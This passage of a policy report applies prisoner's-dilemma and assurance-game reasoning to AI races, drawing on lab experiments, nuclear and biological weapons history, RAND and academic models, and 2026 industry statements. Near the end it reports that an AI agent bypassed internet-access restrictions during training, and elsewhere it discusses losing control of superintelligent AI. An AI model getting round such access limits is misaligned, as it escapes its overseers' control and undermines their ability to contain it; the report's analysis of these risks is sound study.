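Van Lange and Visser also let participants move between five versions of the game that differed in how much each player's result depended on the other. When a partner always defected, participants cooperated less and moved to versions in which he could affect them less. Competitors moved away from tit-for-tat partners too. Withdrawing like this limits the damage for everyone, but countries that share a danger can't do it. It probably also makes a competitor's view of people even harder to correct, because the partners who might have changed his mind are the ones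 who leave.

Long experience of rivals is therefore weaker evidence that a race is inevitable when it comes from someone who raced throughout. Like the country that raced for twenty years, that person would have much the same record whether he was right or wrong about his rivals.

### One game under two names

If expectations matter as much as the theory implies, changing expectations alone should change behaviour. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) came close to testing this. They had 48 male Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payoffs, but half heard it called the Community Game and half the Wall Street Game. In the first round, about two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. A second experiment, with Israeli air force trainees and Hebrew names for the game, produced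 a gap of similar size.

People who knew the players had predicted their choices beforehand. These were the students' dormitory advisers in the American experiment and the trainees' flying instructors in the Israeli one. The players they considered cooperative cooperated no more often than those they considered likely to defect. The predictors also expected the game's name to shift cooperation by only 15 to 20 percentage points, roughly half the actual effect. They put too much weight on character and too little on what the players thought the situation called for. An analyst who studies a foreign leader's personality to forecast whether he will race could make the same mistake.

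The name might have made people want to cooperate, or it might have made them expect the other player to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested these explanations in *Social framing effects*. They also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference vanished when only one player controlled her own action, so that she had nobody's choice to predict, and when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made players want to cooperate, it should have done so in these versions too. The results fit the view that names work by changing what players expect of each other.

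This result is consistent with the earlier one, that beliefs make no difference in a single prisoner's dilemma, if many of the players didn't rank the outcomes by money alone. Someone who would feel bad about cheating a cooperator, but doesn't want to be cheated himself, has assurance payoffs even when the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. His choice depends on what he expects the other player to do, so a name can lead him to cooperate or to defect.

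Later studies support the role of beliefs more strongly than the effect of any particular name. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players took turns in a repeated game, and they contributed *more* when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' beliefs about each other and about each other's beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed results for framing in games where people contribute to a common pool, but people's attitudes to others and beliefs about them both predicted how much they gave. So we can't assume that calling something a "race" always makes people race. The word matters if it changes what they expect of their rivals, and that depends on what they already associate with it.

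### Groups that face a common loss

In these experiments a player risked only a smaller payment. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) added the risk of a disaster in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept what was left of their €40. If not, they all lost their remaining money with a probability that the students knew from the start. That probability was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

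A group could reach the target if each student paid €2 a round, or €20 in all. The table compares the results with what each student could expect if all six paid that share and if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Each student's money if all pay €20 | Each student's average if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
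| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

In the bottom row, students who paid nothing did better than they would have by reaching the target, so those groups' failures are not evidence that cooperation broke down. At 50%, paying and not paying left students with the same amount on average. Only the top row tests whether people can cooperate when it is clearly worth it, and half of those groups failed.

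They failed although they needed very little trust. Suppose a student facing the 90% risk must pay either his full €20 or nothing, and the group can't succeed without him. If he pays and the others pay their shares, he keeps €20. If he pays and they don't, he has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €20, which is worth €2. If he pays nothing, he has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4, whatever the others do. He should therefore pay if he thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the others will. With a threshold that low, pessimism alone probably doesn't explain why five groups in ten failed. More likely, they failed because no single student's share was indispensable at the start. Each could hold back in the early rounds and hope that the others would make up the difference, just as a country might hope to be one of the three outside a treaty that needs only seven.

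Unlike the previous experiment, in which students knew exactly where the danger began, Barrett and Dannenberg's (2012) *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* examined what happens when people don't know this. The 400 participants played in groups of ten, and each could give up to 20 chips to a common fund. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they intended to give, but neither was binding.

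Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Other groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and they cooperated about as well. Cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. These groups often set themselves ambitious targets but usually gave fewer than 100 chips, so they were sure to suffer the loss.

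The difference comes from the payoffs. With a known threshold of 150, a player who sees that the other nine will give 135 chips can give the missing 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to cooperation, as in an assurance game. With an uncertain threshold, each additional chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, plus the €0.05 that every chip returns, but the more expensive chips cost €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. All the players would be better off if everyone gave all their chips, but each does better by keeping the expensive ones, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

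Warning people that disaster lies somewhere ahead may therefore restrain them much less than telling them where it lies. Knowing the location also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which both firms know the safety threshold and can agree to stay below it. If they had to guess the threshold, each firm would have a reason to go a little further, since each small step adds only a little danger, which the firm shares with its rival.

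The comparison with real races has limits. Participants in both experiments played for small sums and could lose no more than the experimenters had given them. They could also see how much the group had collected or promised, information that rivals running secret programmes lack.

### What people think others are willing to do

Members of small laboratory groups can watch each other, but people in a whole society have to guess what others will do, and they may guess badly. To measure how well people guess, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country they thought would do so.

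Worldwide, 69% said they would give the 1%, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others would. Respondents underestimated others' willingness in all 125 countries. People who thought more of their fellow citizens were willing were also more likely to be willing themselves.

For somebody who will do his part only if enough others do theirs, an error of this size can decide the matter. With the assurance payoffs used in earlier sections, the belief threshold is 2/3. A person with those payoffs who expects 43% of others to cooperate will hold back, and at the true figure of 69% he would, just, take part. (The payoffs are only an illustration, since nobody knows how people rank the outcomes in this case.)

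The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some of the 69% who told an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income would not actually pay. The guess of 43% might even be a better forecast of how many would. The survey also can't show that low expectations cause people to hold back, because willing people may simply assume that others resemble them. But there is some experimental evidence that expectations affect giving. In an earlier study of Americans, the same economists told a random selection of participants how many of their fellow citizens supported action on the climate, and those participants then gave more to a climate charity.

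The survey provides little direct evidence about the people who decide whether a country or a company races, because few of them are ordinary citizens. But it shows that a majority can be willing to act without knowing that it is a majority. When someone reports that "nobody would agree to slow down", it is reasonable to ask whether anyone has checked how many would.

### A race between two companies

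Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model by Han and colleagues into a game with human players. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company in a race for technological supremacy against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Safe play earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe play earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was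 ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

Unsafe play created a risk of a setback, which only a winner could suffer and which wiped out all of the winner's earnings from the race. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's appetite for gambling to affect how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction came true. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it did behave somewhat differently.

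To see what the players faced, suppose that each had to be either safe throughout or unsafe throughout in a race of nine rounds. The payoffs in points would be:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game, threshold 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game, threshold 3% | 56% |

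On these figures, players at the 90% risk should have been safe nearly all the time, because even a very suspicious player does better that way, yet they were unsafe in more than half of their choices. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which changes the calculation. A player who is unsafe just once in nine rounds against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize, with only a ninth of the maximum risk of a setback. At the 90% setting this is worth about 99 points, against 59 for staying safe. Every player therefore had a reason to take one more unsafe step than the rival, whatever the maximum risk, and to fear that the rival would do the same. This may be why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

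With their predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in the simpler analysis. This is consistent with unsafe play spreading from one competitor to the other, and with the reciprocity people show in laboratory experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

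The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds after a player's own safe move were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). They warn that these associations don't show that one round's choice caused the next. The experiment also did not measure what players expected before they moved, so a player who answers an unsafe move with another may be updating his forecast, punishing the rival, or trying not to fall behind.

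The result in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is even more fragile. It holds for players in pairs where both had been safe in the previous round. The effect is barely significant with one set of controls (p = 0.048) and not significant without the control for a player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The idea that those who are behind take more risks is plausible, and the subversion region in Roussel and colleagues' model depends on it, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

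The experiment also did not directly test a shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the company that had won. A player who lost the race suffered no setback, even if he had been unsafe in every round, and his rival's recklessness put him in no danger.

Researchers have since tested AI language models in similar games. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven models and found that their average rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. They also tested how well another, smaller model understood the game. It could state the rules but often lost track of the score, so such choices may not reflect any strategy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six recent models consistently defected in games played once. The most effective ways to restore cooperation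 were binding contracts and a mediator that both players could let decide for them.

### Three beliefs about weapons

Past arms races had higher stakes than experiments do, but they lack a control group. In each of the three cases below, governments or their advisers formed a belief about who would build a weapon, and later evidence showed how wrong it was. The cases were chosen to show that such errors happen, so we can't infer from them how often they do.

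**The German atomic bomb.** Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, in a letter drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, were refugees who knew how good German physics was. They feared Germany had a head start and might already be winning.

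Germany had a uranium project, but it stayed small. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the project had done.

The Americans had almost no competition in the race for the bomb. As the first section noted, their belief was false without being self-fulfilling. Fear of a German bomb had started the programme, but the work continued after the German threat had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because he saw no further reason for the project without that threat, a decision he described in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested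 their first bomb that July. By then they had other reasons to continue, including a war with Japan to end, a huge investment to justify and a future rival in Moscow to think about.

The fear may also have helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. Western physicists had stopped publishing research on fission to keep their results from Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed its absence from American and British journals, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was only one influence. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, and Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima.

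The Americans still had good reason to be afraid. A German bomb seemed possible, they had no means of inspection, and no agreement with the enemy was conceivable. If losing such a race means a loss of 100 and the other payoffs are those of the assurance game used as this report's running example, even a 1% chance that the rival is racing is about enough to justify racing. No one can say whether the Soviet Union would have stayed out if there had been no Manhattan Project. The case does show that a very frightening possibility can drive a race on little evidence, and that the race may not end when better evidence arrives.

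**Soviet biological weapons.** The opposite error is to believe that a rival is holding back when it isn't. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered its stocks destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

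The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

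This is about the strongest historical case for the pragmatist's view. One side publicly gave up a weapon and destroyed its stocks, and the other took the opportunity to build more. A paper pledge without inspection failed, as McMahon had warned.

The Soviet side may have had a false belief of its own. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme, which would have undone much of the good Nixon's announcement could do. If both men are right, the American restraint was real, but Soviet leaders didn't believe in it, so it couldn't affect what they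 did.

This testimony is open to doubt, because people who took part in a secret and illegal programme have a motive to say they thought the other side was doing the same. Alibek also describes how an ambitious biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that new genetic engineering methods were too promising for the military to ignore. The Soviet Union might have gone ahead even if it had been certain that the Americans had stopped. It would then have had the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance would have helped.

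The case also doesn't show that American restraint was a mistake. Nixon's advisers had thought germ weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up something it hardly valued. In the payoff notation, S was not much worse than P. The Soviet weapons endangered everybody and harmed people in Sverdlovsk, but a matching American stockpile would not have protected anyone from anthrax. And because the convention had no inspections, we can infer little from its failure about treaties that do have them.

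**Kennedy's fear of twenty-five nuclear states.** The third belief concerned how many countries would join a race. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as twenty-five.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

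It would have been badly wrong to argue in 1963 that each country should get its own nuclear weapons because their spread was inevitable. The number of countries that *could* build a bomb did grow much as people had feared, but a country's ability to build one turned out to be a poor guide to whether it would. Canada, West Germany and Japan all had the industry and the scientists for it, and Sweden did a good deal of research towards a bomb before giving up the idea. Truman's question about the Russians had left out this difference between ability and choice.

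But Kennedy's forecast was conditional. He said that all this might happen "unless we are successful", and he said it to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a forecast that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. A warning of a race can work this way if it comes with something people can do about it, but the same warning presented as a certainty gives them a reason to start building.

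It is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs to the warning or to the treaty. Many of the countries listed in the 1960s as potential nuclear powers may never have wanted the bomb, which is expensive and makes neighbours nervous. Others could rely on American protection, or stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw it, as South Korea did in the 1970s. Signing the treaty would have been easy for countries that had already decided against the bomb, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

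The small number of nuclear states also does not reflect how hard some of them raced. The treaty obliged the United States and the Soviet Union, both members from the beginning, to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race. The world's nuclear stockpiles peaked in 1986, sixteen years after the treaty took effect, at about 70,000 warheads, and those two countries owned nearly all of them.

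## The argument among AI developers and governments

Since 2024, American officials and executives have argued about advanced AI in much the same terms that Truman's advisers used about the hydrogen bomb. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that those who had superintelligence would completely dominate everyone else. On this view, an American slowdown would give China the lead without reducing the danger.

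People who favour racing have other reasons. Racing would bring the benefits of AGI sooner. Safety researchers may learn most from the most advanced systems, in which case slowing down would also slow their work. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

Many opponents accept that the stakes are this high but draw the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree about the payoffs, and therefore about which game the United States and China are playing.

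### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the dispute in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. It gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers.

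Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. Holding back avoids the loss c only if the rival also holds back. If the rival does so with probability p, holding back is at least as good as accelerating when pc ≥ g, so the belief threshold is g/c. When g is larger than c, accelerating is better even if the rival is certain to hold back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When g is smaller, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

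Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, so that g is 2. The size of the shared danger then determines the game:

| c | T | R | P | S | Game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | −2 | −4 | Assurance game | 25% |

According to the RAND report, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger of rushing. Despite its title, the report doesn't claim that the race must be one.

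In this model, a race remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. That follows from a questionable assumption: both countries pay c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country develops AGI first. If they paid only when an accelerating country won, holding back alone would also reduce the danger. With the same numbers, holding back would then be the best reply even to an accelerating rival once c exceeded 8. (A lone accelerator would run less risk as well, so the prisoner's dilemma would last until c reached about 2.7 instead of 2.)

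Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Under grim trigger, a country that breaks the agreement keeps its advantage in speed only until the rival responds. If a is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, and ordinary AI products earn both countries the same at either pace, the agreement holds as long as c is at least ag. In the first row of the table, where a single game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can survive unless AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive before the rival can react. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive within months, and that a rival would need a year to notice cheating, therefore has much more reason to expect a race than someone who expects a ten-year wait with inspections.

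Restraint also depends on income from products sold before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that patient countries can sustain restraint if they earn more during this period when both go slowly than when both accelerate. That condition may not hold in an industry whose revenue comes from its newest models. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the countries wait an average of nine rounds before the one in which it arrives. Assuming that an accelerating country earns the same whatever its rival does, the agreement in the first row would fail if joint acceleration earned each country just 0.1 more a round.

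In the model, both countries have the same payoffs and view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and cite evidence that the United States focuses on building frontier models and China on putting them to use. A government that expects to do nearly as well by adopting AGI second has a small g and little reason to rush.

### Would racing make China race?

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, the starting point is the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind. They then change one payoff at a time:

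| Change | T | R | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| A joint race is more dangerous than supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The reason for the first change is that a race could end badly in several ways. Even if engineers learned to build AI that did what its owners wanted, the owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to stop it, or competition could push people to gradually hand over control to it. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

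The second change rests on doubts about how much the winner would gain. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. An explosive acceleration of AI research could produce a large lead, but would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control. For the last change, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include the value of joint safety research and of agreements that both sides can verify.

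They warn against relying on the exact numbers, and only the ranking matters for their argument. They hold that a race endangers the winner too, but they lower only P for this. Taking 1 off T as well would give T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 by the third row, which is already an assurance game, with a threshold of 50%. The case for an assurance game therefore need not depend on the last row, which relies on optimism about diplomacy.

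Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country can be certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because the country's own racing affects what the rival does. Racing gives the rival a reason to fear losing and may persuade it that mutual restraint can't be achieved. They conclude that a policy of racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They don't say whether a country should race if it could be certain that its rival would.

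When they wrote, they didn't think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to use. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to AGI. A year later, they and a colleague wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

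This evidence weakens the first premise of the inevitability argument, but it also makes it harder to claim that racing provokes the rival. American politicians have talked of an AI race for years. If China still hasn't joined one, then either American conduct hasn't yet amounted to racing or China is harder to provoke than that claim implies. China's restraint so far, if it is restraint, also doesn't show what China would do if it came close to taking the lead.

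A country could also try to deter its rival. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. This would lower T, since a lone racer would probably lose its data centres before it won. But if projects became too well defended for sabotage or cyberattacks to work, states could threaten only missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence is worth that risk.

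### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing often say that the first country to build artificial superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments understand what is at stake and care most about survival. They argue that the same assumptions make racing a mistake:

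- If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished.
- The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped suddenly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control. A system able to defeat a superpower could destroy the country that built it.
- Whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as its enemies, so winning might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

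A supporter could reply that the advantage would build up gradually. But then a rival would have time to catch up, and coming second would no longer be fatal.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, with T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, the same numbers would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did.) The belief threshold is 1/9, so a government that thought its rival 85% likely to cheat would still do better to hold back. They therefore say that inspections need not be close to perfect. They add that satellites can see the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, though they concede this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites.

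They also explain why a government might build the system anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. They would then choose to build it. But they are assuming the 20% is fixed, and an inspected agreement that reduced it to 5% would reverse the decision. This is the inevitability argument expressed in probabilities, and it has the same gap as in 1949. The 20% is their estimate of the risk if the United States holds back without asking for anything in return.

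The weak point in *The Manhattan Trap* is the value it gives T, the payoff for winning alone. It sets T at 2, which makes winning alone barely better than a joint race. Leaders who trust their own engineers and constitution may put T above 10, which would place them in a prisoner's dilemma with the same technology and the same rival. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two rational governments would have no reason to cheat. But each would need to know that the other was frightened as well as rational, and a rival cannot easily observe how much leaders trust their engineers.

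### Where the two sides differ

S is the lowest payoff in all these rankings, so the second premise of the inevitability argument, that racing is the best reply to a racing rival, is common ground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have some doubts, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. The main dispute is whether T is higher than R. That depends on how likely the winner is to keep control, how long its advantage would last and how it would use that advantage.

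They also define restraint differently. In RAND's model, a country that holds back still tries to build AGI, but more carefully, so R includes an even chance of the prize. Katzke and Futerman compare a race with an agreement not to build superintelligence. An official could accept the first kind of restraint and reject the second with the same views about the danger and about China.

### What executives say they would prefer

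At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would prefer a slower pace if others slowed down too. Amodei's reason for not slowing down alone was that foreign rivals were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be hard to reach.

These statements are cheap talk. Like Truman's in 1950, they rank mutual restraint (R) above a mutual race (P), but they don't show whether the speaker ranks racing while others hold back (T) above R. To find out, we would need to know what an executive would do if all his competitors had stopped and couldn't see whether he had.

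Six months later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work, but they did not ask for a pause or make any commitments themselves.

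The statement is also talk, but of a more useful kind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An engineer who privately wants a slower pace can see from the public list of names that many people at rival companies want that option too.

The same statement may also strengthen a pessimistic belief. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* repeated his remark to a wider audience. If readers conclude that nobody else will stop first, they have one more reason not to stop themselves.

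The signatories also agree on less than their number suggests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The missing terms, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), are what would trigger a slowdown, who would certify that companies were complying, and when the limits would end.

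### Promises and pauses

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

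The change shows that an unconditional promise gives little assurance when the company that made it can rewrite it. It is also evidence about Anthropic's payoffs, since a company that won't pause with a competitor close behind puts S below P, like a player in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. With a large lead, a company is freer to be careful, like the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' subversion region.

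The new rule depends on whether a competitor is behind, not on whether the competitor holds back, so it isn't the kind of conditional commitment that supports cooperation. A rival that slows down can't count on Anthropic to do the same until the rival has fallen well behind, which gives it little reason to slow down.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes his three-step plan. AI companies would first bring in independent safety reviewers, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards, and eventually governments would reach global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower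 pace.

Most of this was talk, but two companies made commitments on the first step. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. On paper these promises are unconditional. Once reviewers are inside, the promises become a costly signal, because a company that plans to race ahead in secret has more to lose from being observed than one that doesn't.

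Reviewers could shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, even though they don't slow anyone down. To do so, they would have to see how fast a company's internal systems were improving and tell its competitors. If they report only on whether a model is safe to release, the lag won't change.

Amodei's plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips. RAND's model offers a case for these limits. If they raise the chance that a careful United States still gets there first from 25% to 40%, g falls from 2 to 0.8. At c = 1, this turns the Americans' prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of 80%. To the Chinese government, though, the same limits may look like an attempt to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slowing down competitors as one of a racing country's two priorities. Because the plan asks China to join a global agreement as the last step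 and restricts its chips in the meantime, it needs some way to show that the limits would end if China agreed.

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause training and much other use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an AI agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it made no demand on its competitors.

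So a developer will sometimes hold back while others continue, at least for a while. For OpenAI at that moment, S was apparently higher than P. But the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would cooperate in general, because an exploiter that cared only about its own profits would also stop using a system it couldn't control.

### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead and will stay there. Taken literally, his words mean that A is far larger than B, which makes g large and a prisoner's dilemma likely. But he may be trying to sound determined as a tactic, as in a game of chicken, or to please voters.

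Rendall and colleagues object that he counts only one of a race's three dangers, that the United States could be overtaken. A race also raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. It can cause a war even if it produces no new weapon. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead, and a government that fears it will soon be too far behind to catch up may strike early.

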